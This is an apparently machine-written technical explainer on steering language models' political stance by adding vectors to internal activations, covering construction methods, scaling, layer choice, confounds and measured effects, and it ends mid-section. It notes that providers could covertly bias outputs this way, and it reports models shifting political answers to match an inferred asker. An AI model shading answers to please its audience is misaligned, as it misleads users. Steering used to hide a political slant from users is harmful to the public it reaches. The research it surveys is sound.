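# Activation steering of language models' political stance and its side effects

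## What does it mean to steer a model's political stance?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activations while it generates text. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. Researchers first applied the technique to traits such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. Since about 2025 they have also used it to push a model's answers on policy questions to the left or right. People now use language models to summarise news and to ask about policy, so a political tilt in the answers can reach a large audience.

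### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. To compute these probabilities, the model represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter Meta model from 2023, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

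Inside each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a second component processes each token on its own. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads per layer, 1,024 in all. Activations are the numbers the model computes at any of these points. A steering method can change the whole residual stream or only the output of selected heads. Both approaches work because each layer adds its results to the residual stream, so if a program adds another vector at layer 15, the later layers process it along with everything else.

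We can expect such an addition to have a political effect because of the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a model encodes many high-level concepts as directions in the space of its activations. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) tested this for ideology in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They trained probes, which are simple regressions, to predict how liberal or conservative a US lawmaker is from the activations of a model that is about to write a statement in that lawmaker's name. They counted a concept as linear if a linear probe predicted it well and a more flexible probe did no better. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the best linear probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.854 with the lawmakers' actual scores, compared with 0.855 for the best non-linear probe. Probes trained on randomly shuffled scores reached only about 0.15, so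 the high correlation was not simply a result of having enough activations to fit any set of scores.

A probe can predict ideology from something that only correlates with it, so a successful probe does not show that its direction controls the model's political stance. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes two effects to expect from a direction that governs a behaviour. Adding the direction should produce the behaviour, and ablation, which removes the activation's component along that direction, should suppress the behaviour.

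Kim and colleagues steered Llama-2-7b-chat by adding a political direction at different strengths, written α. Each time, they gave it the same prompt, which asked for a statement about immigration beginning "Regarding immigration, I believe that". Without steering, the statement supported a humane approach and a path to citizenship, but also mentioned "the legitimate concerns of border security". At α = −20, toward the liberal end, it left out border security and discussed "systemic injustices" and the struggle for immigrant rights. At α = +20, it supported controlled, merit-based immigration and favored "freedom and liberty" over "socialism or globalism". The +20 statement also contains the non-word "enforled", which may be chance. These α values can't be compared with those in other studies, because each method scales its vectors differently.

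### From pairs of prompts to party politics

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) traces the idea of editing activations to controlled-generation methods of around 2020, in which a separate classifier nudged the activations toward a target attribute. Those methods needed repeated backward passes through the network. In 2023 Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed in *Activation Addition* that they could steer a model with simple subtraction instead. They ran the model on two opposed prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the scaled difference while the model completed some other text. With this change, GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions of an unrelated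 sentence that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered attention heads instead of the residual stream in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained a probe on every head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones, then shifted only the heads with the most accurate probes. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time on held-out answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions built around common misconceptions, the method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The researchers also found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness.

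A vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of contrastive pairs. The two prompts in each pair contained the same two-option question but ended with different answer letters. This method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), is still a common way to build a steering vector.

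They tested the method on seven behaviours in the chat versions of Llama 2, and the effects were less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user), the probability fell from 0.63 in both cases, to 0.60 when the vector was added and 0.56 when it was subtracted. Some of the sycophancy questions were about political typology, so this result is an early warning for work on steering political stance.

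Later research supports this warning. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a vector that works on some inputs can have a weaker effect, no effect or even the opposite effect on others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites the same work for the finding that the dataset used to derive a vector often explains its success better than the choice of model does.

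Kim and colleagues applied the technique to politics by combining Li and colleagues' method for selecting attention heads with their own probes for lawmakers' ideology. They steered essays written by Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, all from the 2023 generation of models. At almost the same time, in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered with the difference between average head activations for opposing classes instead of probe weights. They reported that the models' stance shifted in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

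### Measuring stance

Stance here means the position that a generated answer takes on a policy question. It is a property of the text and implies nothing about beliefs inside the model. A person or a program has to score it, and the studies do this in different ways.

The Political Compass Test (PCT) is a questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as the claim that economic globalisation, if inevitable, should primarily serve humanity rather than transnational corporations. Respondents choose from four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option. A secret scoring key converts their answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one economic (left-right) and one social (libertarian-authoritarian). In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the key by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. In their version, 18 propositions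 count toward the economic axis, 43 toward the social axis and one toward neither.

The test's main weakness with language models is that answering habits unrelated to a question's content can be mistaken for political views. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model which always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, a clearly authoritarian result even though the model ignored every question. Random answers average out near the centre, so a steering vector that merely scrambled a model's answers could appear to make the model more moderate. Debevc and colleagues add that the propositions date from 2001 and that the point (0, 0) need not be the political centre of any actual public.

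Rating essays avoids fixed answer options, because the model writes freely and a rater places the text on a scale. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score each essay from 1 to 7. Because a judge model may have its own slant, they compared its scores with the average of ten human raters (three Democrats, four independents, three Republicans). Agreement was high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, but the comparison covered only 21 essays, all by Llama-2-7b-chat. This is limited evidence for relying on GPT-4o, which went on to rate more than a thousand essays. The direction of the scale is also inconsistent, since 7 means strongly liberal in the published rating prompt but the results treat averages below 4 as liberal.

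A simpler way to measure stance is to use multiple-choice questions written by a language model, with answer options that stand for opposite sides. The researcher reads off the probability that the tested model gives each letter, so no judge is needed. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 write two of their seven question sets. They found that activations at the answer position always separate by letter, A from B, whatever the content. A set captures the intended behaviour only if the activations also separate by meaning. Results from letter choices also may not carry over to written paragraphs. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) lists weak transfer to open-ended text among the limits of early vectors built from ready-made multiple-choice answers.

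DW-NOMINATE is a statistical model from political science that uses the record of how every member of the US Congress voted on every bill to place each member on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). Kim and colleagues trained their probes to predict the scores of the 552 politicians of the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021, president included). The scores are well validated for legislators, but a generated paragraph has no voting record, so its only score is the one a probe predicts. The scale is also specific to American party politics.

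In that study, two measures of political stance gave different results for the same models. GPT-4o's ratings put the unsteered essays of all three models on the liberal side. The probes, run on other unsteered essays about the same nine topics, gave averages slightly to the right of zero (0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama and 0.048 for Vicuna). Some of the gap may be due to the prompts, since one set asked for an overview of the topic and the other began with "I believe that". Even so, it isn't safe to assume that the probe's zero marks the political centre.

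### Where an unsteered model starts

On most of these instruments, most models start left of centre. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that Rozado gave eleven political tests to 24 models in 2024 and found that most answers leaned left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. All six scored left on the PCT and on a typology quiz by the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute. On 1,540 Pew survey questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 57 to 63% of the time, and 75 to 82% of the time on the most partisan questions. Among open models, the lean grows with size. Gurgurov and colleagues saw this in the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse families, and Debevc and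 colleagues saw it in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

Tests do find a left lean in language models, but it depends on who seems to be asking and on the task. When Törnberg and Schimmel added only that the person asking was a conservative Republican, the share of Democrat-like answers on 500 partisan questions fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Saying the asker was a progressive Democrat changed the answers far less. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found the same left lean on a Swiss voter questionnaire, but on actual Swiss referenda the same models agreed most with centrist parties. Two of the models voted No on 83 to 94% of proposals, both progressive and conservative.

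A model's news summaries can lean the opposite way from its PCT answers. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), Gemma 3 27B summarised a balanced mix of left, centre and right articles, and 65.6% of its output leaned right. Its PCT answers lean left on about 70% of the economic items.

Setting α = 0 therefore gives a model's usual answer to a particular kind of question, which need not be politically neutral. Steering equally hard in opposite directions can have unequal effects. In Kim and colleagues' example on same-sex marriage, the unsteered Llama-2-7b-chat already called marriage to the person one loves a fundamental human right. At α = −20 it said almost the same thing, because it had little room to move further in that direction. At α = +20 it first said that everyone may marry whom they choose, then defined marriage as between a man and a woman.

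*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA adds the same vector however much of the target behaviour is already present, so the steering strength (α) alone does not determine where the output ends up. A result such as "α = 10 moves the model right" should therefore include the model's starting position.

### Who steers, and for what purpose

Most published political work comes from academic groups, and one of their aims is to understand mechanisms. If adding a direction changes the model's stance, the direction does more than correlate with ideology. The same probes can also serve as a monitor. Kim and colleagues used them to colour an essay word by word according to the slant the activations indicated.

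Gurgurov and colleagues see steering as a way to reduce slant in deployed systems. A third purpose is to simulate respondents or debaters with a range of views for social scientists. This is usually done with a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with given politics, but such prompts work better for some positions than others. When Debevc and colleagues told seven Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to answer as an authoritarian left-winger, on average 74% of the economic answers went left, but only 48% of the social answers went in the authoritarian direction, slightly below chance.

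Kim and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that malicious actors or AI providers could use steering to deliver deliberately biased output and bypass public discussion of fairness. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have. The provider does, as does anyone who runs an open model. Because the steering vector is added during the model's computation, inspecting the prompt would not reveal it.

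## How is a left-right steering vector built and applied?

A researcher who wants a left-right steering vector goes through four steps:

1. Collect contrastive pairs, for example the same question about rent control followed by a left-wing answer in one text and a right-wing answer in the other.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activation at one layer and one token position.
3. Combine the recorded activations into a single direction v that points from left to right.
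4. Let the model write, and add a multiple of v at the chosen layer each time it produces a token.

If h is the activation, the last step replaces it with

h + αv

so a positive α pushes right and a negative α pushes left. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, notes that Turner and colleagues' original method added the vector at a single token position, while contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds it at every generated token. Kim and colleagues also add theirs at every token. A slanted opening sentence then goes on influencing the rest of an essay alongside the vector itself.

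### Five ways to compute the direction

CAA takes a difference of means. With N pairs, where rᵢ is the activation for the right-leaning text of pair i and lᵢ the activation for the left-leaning one,

v = (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − lᵢ)

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and two pairs had the differences (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0). Averaging these gives the vector (2, 1, 0). The first number rises by 2 in both pairs, so its average is 2, while the second rises by 2 in only one pair, so its average is 1. Over hundreds of pairs, incidental differences in random directions mostly cancel, leaving the differences that are consistent across pairs.

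Kim and colleagues used the weights of their probes as directions. An attention head in Llama-2-7b-chat outputs a vector x of 128 numbers, and its probe predicts a lawmaker's ideology score y as θ·x, with the weights θ that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The second term is a penalty that keeps the weights small, which helps when 552 lawmakers are the only examples. They then changed the output of each of the K heads with the most accurate probes to

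x′ = x + ασθ

σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations, so heads whose output normally varies more get a larger push. Conservative lawmakers have higher scores, so θ points to the political right. The formula as written does not rescale θ to a fixed length, so a larger λ would shrink the weights and weaken the push at the same α.

When the labels are two parties rather than a scale, logistic regression fits better. It estimates the probability that a text is Republican as

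P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and the steering vector is the weight vector scaled to unit length, w/‖w‖. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained a probe of this kind at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The tweets are not matched pairs. The contrast is between everything one party's members posted and everything the other's did.

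Principal component analysis looks for the direction along which the differences dᵢ = rᵢ − lᵢ are largest overall, which is the unit vector v that maximises

Σ (v·dᵢ)²

In the toy example, the first principal component is about (0.85, 0.53, 0), close to the direction of the average, (0.89, 0.45, 0). The result changes if the researcher first subtracts the average difference from each dᵢ. The two toy differences then become (0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first component becomes (0, 1, 0), the axis on which the pairs differ instead of the one they share. Centring can still work well on real data. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found the centred version the strongest of five methods on non-political behaviours, presumably because real pairs vary in how strongly they show the trait. A principal component also has no built-in sign, so someone has to check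 which end is right-wing. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the political lean of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds its directions without political labels. It learns a dictionary d₁ … dₘ such that any activation is approximately

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

with nearly all of the f values at zero for any given text. Each dⱼ is a column of the autoencoder's decoder matrix, and steering with feature j means setting v = dⱼ. Labels come in only when the researcher chooses j. Tam trained a dictionary of 32,768 directions for the 4,096-number activations of Llama 3.1 8B, with at most 64 active at once. One feature responds to attacks on the administration over tax enforcement, immigration, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responds to tweets about voting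 rights, and its top 30 were all Democratic. Vectors built from such features ought to be narrower than a probe trained on everything, but Tam used them only to interpret the probe direction and steered with the probe. Akar considers SAE steering harder to evaluate than the other recipes and sees no clear advantage for it in comparable settings.

### What a given strength means

The toy average (2, 1, 0) has length √5, or about 2.24. Dividing by that length gives the unit vector u ≈ (0.89, 0.45, 0). Take an activation h = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and add u at two strengths:

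- At strength 4, the result is (4.58, 3.79, 2), with length 6.27.
- At 20% of h's length, which is a strength of 0.6, the result is (1.54, 2.27, 2), with length 3.39.

The push at strength 4 more than doubles the activation's length, while the 20% push increases it by 13%. If the researcher had skipped the division and added 4 × (2, 1, 0), the result would have been (9, 6, 2), which has length 11.

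All of these pushes leave the third number at 2. But later layers rescale an activation to a standard size before they use it, so a number's effect depends on its share of the total length. The third number's share is 0.67 before steering, 0.59 after the 20% push, 0.32 after the push at strength 4, and 0.18 after the push with the undivided vector. Each push therefore weakens whatever the model had stored there, even though it is unrelated to the steering vector.

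Published α values have no common unit. The table gives the values from three political studies and one non-political study. The non-political one, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct toward obeying a developer's system prompt when it conflicts with the user's request.

| Study | What α multiplies | Values of α |
|---|---|---|
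| Kim and colleagues | Probe weights times the head's standard deviation, at 16 to 96 heads | −30 to 30 |
| Potter and colleagues | A principal-component direction, at six layers (8B) or eight layers (70B) | 1.1 (8B), 1.6 (70B) |
| Tam | Probe direction times the length of the activation, at one layer | 0.15 to 0.3, in either direction |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | A unit vector averaged from four probes, at one layer | Best result at 7 |

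These numbers alone aren't enough to compare how strongly the studies steered their models. The strength also depends on how many layers are steered, because an addition at one layer carries forward to the next, where the program may add another. Activations also tend to grow longer with depth, so a fixed vector has a smaller relative effect in later layers.

Stating strength as a fraction of the activation's length avoids much of this trouble if the definition is exact. Tam describes strength in one place as proportional to the activation's existing projection onto the probe direction, and in another as 15 to 30% of the activation's length. In the toy example, the projection of h onto u is 1.79, so "20%" would mean a push of 0.36 under the first definition and 0.6 under the second. An activation with no partisan component would get no push under the first definition.

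Some interventions set the component along u instead of adding a fixed amount. Ablation removes it:

h − (u·h)u

which turns (1, 2, 2) into (−0.6, 1.2, 2). Projection steering moves it to a chosen target T:

h + (T − u·h)u

so every activation ends at the same point along u wherever it began. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared this with plain addition at matched scale and found almost the same behaviour, with a peak success rate of 0.522 against 0.530. The main benefit of projection steering was more coherent text at extreme strengths.

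### Choosing the layer and the heads

The partisan signal in Llama 3.1 8B builds up over the first half of its 32 layers. Tam measured it with AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen Republican tweet further right than a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.53 to 0.70 in layers 0 to 4, reached 0.89 by layer 13, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and stayed above 0.92 through the last layer. The last layer had the highest score, but Tam steered at layer 18. A change at the last layer directly affects the next-token probabilities, with no later layers to process it, and at layer 14 the representation has only just begun to stabilize.

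Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from 2023. Probes on many attention heads in layers 10 to 20 predicted lawmakers' scores with a rank correlation of around 0.8. Steering was effective in the early-to-middle layers but had almost no effect from the middle layers to the last, even though probes on some late heads predicted ideology very well, including Vicuna's best probe, in layer 24 of 32.

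The number of heads to steer, K, is a separate choice, and Kim and colleagues tried six values from 16 to 96. When they averaged the predictions of the best heads, accuracy improved up to about 32 heads, where the correlation for Llama-2-7b-chat reached 0.87, and then levelled off. Steering kept improving with more heads, so choosing K by predictive accuracy alone would have set it too low.

Instead of picking one layer, *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) combines vectors from layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Each layer's vector gets a quality score

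q = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × min(separation/2, 1)

where accuracy measures how well the vector classifies the opposing texts, and separation is the gap between the two groups' average projections divided by their pooled standard deviation. The weights are the scores divided by their sum, and the final vector has unit length. The formula is gentle on bad layers. A layer with accuracy 0.9 and separation 2 scores 0.94, while one with accuracy 0.6 and separation 0.5, not much better than guessing, still scores 0.46 and so gets about half as much weight. The method builds a separate vector for each language and for the economic and social axes, which avoids squeezing both kinds of politics into a single line.

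Potter and colleagues tried different layers and coefficients, read example answers, and kept the settings that looked best. They chose the 15th to 20th layers from the end in the 8B model and the 53rd to 60th from the end in the 70B model. Such a search can find good settings, but it also makes the examples they show a poor guide to how well the vector works on new questions.

### Choosing the text and the token

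An activation recorded after the model has read a right-wing paragraph need not be the best source for making it write one. Ye and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. They kept the injection method fixed and changed only the text and token position that supplied the activations. The target behaviours included mentioning a given concept, writing with many emoji, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. A run counted as a success if a judge model found both the target behaviour and readable text. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were:

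| Source text | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The answer-only texts show the behaviour most plainly but produced the weakest vectors. The best vectors came from the last token before the model starts to answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do more than what the text already contains. They tested this on small tasks such as giving the antonym of "big", which is complete once the word "small" appears. Activations from just before the answer steered far better than activations from texts that already contained it. When they removed the about-to-answer direction from vectors built on complete exchanges, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma and from 0.527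 to 0.334 in Qwen.

By this standard, Kim and colleagues chose their text well, because their prompts end with "In 2019, [NAME] said that", just before the model would generate the lawmaker's words. Tam read activations at the last token of finished tweets, which is closer to the answer-only condition. This comparison is only suggestive, because Ye and colleagues tested no political behaviours and no supervised probes like Tam's. They also report each source's best result over a grid of layers and strengths, so someone using a single preset would probably get weaker results.

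Chat models wrap each message in formatting tokens that mark where the user stops and the assistant starts. Akar points out that the number of these tokens differs between models, and that this can change the best position for reading activations. The last token may therefore be a word in one model and a formatting token in another.

### What else the vector can pick up

A difference of means captures every consistent difference between the two sets of texts, and ideology is seldom the only one. Texts from a questionnaire, for example, can easily also differ in whether they agree with the statements. Suppose the second number in the toy example encodes agreement. In the pair with difference (2, 2, 0), the right-leaning text agrees with its statement and the left-leaning text disagrees. The average (2, 1, 0) then mixes ideology with agreement, so steering right with it would also make the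 model more willing to agree with left-wing statements. Adding a third pair with difference (2, −2, 0), in which the right-leaning text disagrees and the left-leaning text agrees, removes the agreement component by bringing the average to (2, 0, 0).

In 440 prompts, most of their data, Potter and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a politically independent person or a typical Democrat and say whether a statement from a political quiz should be true. To keep the direction from representing agreement versus disagreement, they added 90 prompts for a short speech by an Independent or a Democratic candidate on one of 45 topics, since a speech has no statement to agree with. The quiz prompts still outnumber the speeches by almost five to one, so the speeches dilute any agreement component but may not remove it.

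Their contrast also runs from Democrat to independent, not from left to right. The two roles differ partly in whether they take a side, so the vector can also encode declining to take one. This fits one of their examples, in which the steered 8B model, asked whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation, answered that it would not take a stance.

Panickssery and colleagues found that answer letters affect activations, so the letters can enter the vector in the same way. If the right-wing option is B in every pair, the average difference contains "B minus A", and the vector may then shift multiple-choice results without changing the content of an essay. Assigning the letters at random cancels this component, just as the third toy pair cancelled agreement.

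Topic words are harder to remove because the parties talk about different things. The Republican and Democratic features in Tam's dictionary are active on whole subjects, such as immigration enforcement or voting rights, and not only on positions about them. A vector trained on the parties' tweets may therefore change the subject of the model's output as well as its stance. Individual habits can also help a probe predict party. Tam mentions that Senator Rand Paul tweets "Happy Festivus" every December. The greeting has no partisan content, but a probe trained on it can still identify his party, unless the training set excludes all his tweets.

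Comparing a probe's accuracy with chance does not reveal such shortcuts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues, studying conflicting instructions, trained a classifier on surface facts alone: the kind of conflict, the phrasing of the two instructions, and which side held which instruction. It predicted the winner with 80% balanced accuracy. Their best probe reached 97%, so about 17 points of its accuracy came from something beyond those facts. An equivalent check for politics would measure how well topic, length and author predict party before treating a probe's accuracy as evidence that the activations encode party itself.

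As a different check, Kim and colleagues took probes trained only on lawmakers and applied them, unchanged, to prompts written in the name of 400 American news outlets. The predictions correlated with Ad Fontes Media's ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.798 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. A probe that had only memorised lawmakers' names could not predict the outlets' slant this well. This is good evidence for a shared left-right direction, though a name was the main cue in both tests.

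Even a well-chosen activation mostly encodes things other than the target behaviour. Ye and colleagues compared activations recorded with and without the instruction that sets this behaviour, keeping the final question and the start of the answer the same. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. They got stronger vectors by subtracting the shared part.

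### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

At layer 18, Tam's mean-difference direction separated the parties' tweets with an AUC of 0.715, while the trained probe reached 0.945. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. Tam steered only with the probe, so the experiment does not show whether the probe also steers better than the mean-difference direction.

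A gap like this can arise simply because the two methods have different aims. Suppose right-leaning texts differ from left-leaning ones by (2, 1) on average, and that within each group the first number has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.5. The mean difference points along (2, 1). The best separator divides each average difference by the variance of that number, which gives (0.5, 4). The second number gets more weight because its difference, though smaller, is more reliable. If the values follow a bell curve, the mean difference separates the groups with an AUC of 0.81, and the best separator does so with an AUC of 0.94.

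Steering has a different goal, which is to turn a left-leaning activation into a plausible right-leaning one. The separator points almost entirely along the second number, so a push of length 4 in its direction moves that number by about eight standard deviations, to values the model never produces on its own. The push barely changes the first number, where most of the left-right difference lies.

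Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared directions built by different methods, a test missing from the political work. They used three methods: difference of means, logistic regression, and the variance-adjusted difference Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two groups and Σ describes how activations vary within a group. All three directions separated cases in which the model followed the system prompt over the user from cases in which it followed the user instead, with accuracies between 0.81 and 0.97. Yet the directions were very different, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 between the plain and variance-adjusted mean differences and 0.30 between the most similar pair of methods.

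They then steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four conflicts, such as JSON against plain text or past against present tense. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of the readable answers. The variance-adjusted direction, the best separator on these conflicts, raised this only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. A logistic-regression probe trained on all the conflicts together also steered weakly, apparently because the conflicts with the largest differences dominated it. Training one probe per conflict and averaging the four raised the figure to 53.0%. At a strength of 5, the average reached 39.5%, while the individual probes reached between 11% and 26%.

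This result weakens the case for choosing a political vector by its accuracy, as the quality weights in *Steering Towards Fairness* do. But it covers only one model and four aspects of format, so it does not show which recipe is best for ideology. Nor does it support the mean difference, which the steering comparison left out. A closer political counterpart to the successful recipe would average separate probes for immigration, abortion, taxes and other issues with equal weight.

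A fair comparison of candidate vectors requires steering with each at the same normalised strength and scoring the answers. The scoring must also exclude broken text. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' settings, the automatic checker counted 27.6% of answers as following the system prompt, twice the unsteered rate, even though 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops.

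## How far does the stance move as steering gets stronger?

The main measurements come from a study by Kim and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They had three chat models from 2023, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, write essays on nine issues: climate change, trust in science, free speech, the regulation of social media, immigration, gun control, abortion, LGBTQ+ rights and same-sex marriage. They steered 16, 32, 48, 64, 80 or 96 attention heads at seven strengths, from α = −30 (liberal) to α = +30 (conservative) in steps of 10. Each combination of model, issue, strength and head count produced one essay, for a total of 1,134.

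The prompt made it easier for steering to have a visible effect. The researchers wrote the opening words of each answer ("Regarding abortion, I believe that"), which made it hard for the model to decline or list arguments on both sides instead of stating a view. The issues are mostly cultural, and none is directly about taxes, wages or welfare.

GPT-4o then rated each essay's political slant from 1 to 7. Its ratings had earlier closely matched those of human raters on a small sample.

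### What changed with strength

In all three models, the average essay became more conservative as α increased. With 64 or more heads, the correlation between α and the rated slant, where higher ratings mean more conservative text, was 0.607 for Llama, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna.

The three correlations cover only the half of the essays steered with more heads, 189 per model. Steering worked better with more heads, so correlations over all six head counts would probably be lower. Adding heads is a second way to strengthen steering, because at the same α, a run with 96 heads makes six times as many changes per token as a run with 16.

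Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion. The correlations for free speech and trust in science were smaller but still positive. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion, so the model's stance can shift further. Essays on free speech may also be harder to rate, since both American parties claim it as a value.

On some issues, especially gun control and climate change, the models also wrote much longer essays when steered to the left than when steered to the right. Kim and colleagues think this might reflect a difference in how liberals and conservatives argue. The difference in length also makes stance harder to measure, because a short essay gives the rater less evidence.

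To find where steering takes effect, the researchers steered early and late layers of Llama separately. α correlated with slant at 0.540 when they steered layers 1 to 21, but at −0.022, effectively zero, when they steered layers 22 to 32. At α = +20, steering the earlier layers made the model write that marriage "should only be between a man and a woman", while steering the later ones left it defending everyone's right to marry the person they love. However, only one of Llama's ten most predictive heads is in layer 22 or later, so the late group may have contained fewer heads and been steered less strongly overall.

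The researchers stopped at ±30 because beyond that point, fewer than 40% of the essays from each of the three models were coherent.

They also tested whether the vector works on events too recent to appear in Llama 2's pre-training data, which ends in September 2022. They chose the 2023 strike by the United Auto Workers, a US union, and the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 US law that supports nuclear energy. GPT-4o condensed a Wikipedia article on each event into neutral bullet points, and the researchers put these in the prompt. Seven strengths and three wordings of the request gave 21 essays per event. The correlation between α and slant was 0.470 for the strike and 0.479 for the law. These figures are imprecise because there were so few essays, and a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval around 0.479 at roughly 0.06 to 0.75.

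In the example essays, steering changed the model's position on the strike but only its reasons for supporting the ADVANCE Act. Without steering, the model mostly repeated the bullet points about the strike. At α = −20 it praised the workers' "solidarity and collective action", and at α = +20 it wrote a single sentence calling the strike unnecessary and the unions' demands excessive. The model supported the ADVANCE Act at all three strengths, but it stressed the climate crisis and marginalized communities at −20 and energy security and dependence on Russia and China at +20. GPT-4o's ratings measure an essay's political slant, which can change a lot while the position on the policy stays the same.

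### What a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 means for a single essay

A correlation describes how reliably ratings rise with α across many essays. It leaves a lot of room for single essays to go the other way. Suppose the average rating rises in a straight line and single essays scatter around it in a bell curve. The seven strengths have a standard deviation of 20, so −30 and +30 are three standard deviations apart. If the correlation is r, the average ratings at the two ends differ by 3r standard deviations, while essays written at the same strength still scatter with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). From this we can estimate how often the essay with the higher α is actually the more conservative of two:

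| Model | Correlation | Share of variance that α explains | Correct order when α differs by 10 | Correct order when α differs by 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.607 | 37% | 61% | 95% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.396 | 16% | 56% | 82% |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.381 | 15% | 56% | 81% |

These are estimates from the published correlations, not counts of real essays. Raising α by one step would make the next essay more conservative only slightly more than half the time. Even between the lowest and highest α, the essay written at the higher α would be the less conservative one in almost one pair in five from Mistral or Vicuna. The averages can still rise smoothly, because in the runs with 64 or more heads each model has 27 essays at each strength, and an average of 27 independent essays varies only about a fifth as much as a single essay.

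Some of the scatter in the table comes from pooling nine issues and three head counts. For example, an unsteered essay on climate change may start further left than one on free speech. Steering on one issue with fixed settings might therefore give more predictable results than the table suggests.

A correlation also doesn't measure how far the ratings move. Ratings that rise from 3.0 to 3.6 in a perfectly straight line have a correlation of 1, while ratings that rise from 2 to 5 with a lot of scatter might have a correlation of 0.5. Kim and colleagues conclude from Llama's higher correlation that it is more sensitive to steering than the other two models, but the correlation may instead be higher because its essays' ratings vary less at each steering strength. To tell which, we would need the slope, in rating points per unit of α, and steering of equal size in each model.

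### The expected shape of the curve

A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes with the dose. For steering, the simplest model uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a right-leaning answer. Log-odds of 0 mean p is 50%, and negative values mean a left-leaning answer is more likely.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the log-odds are −1 + 0.5α:

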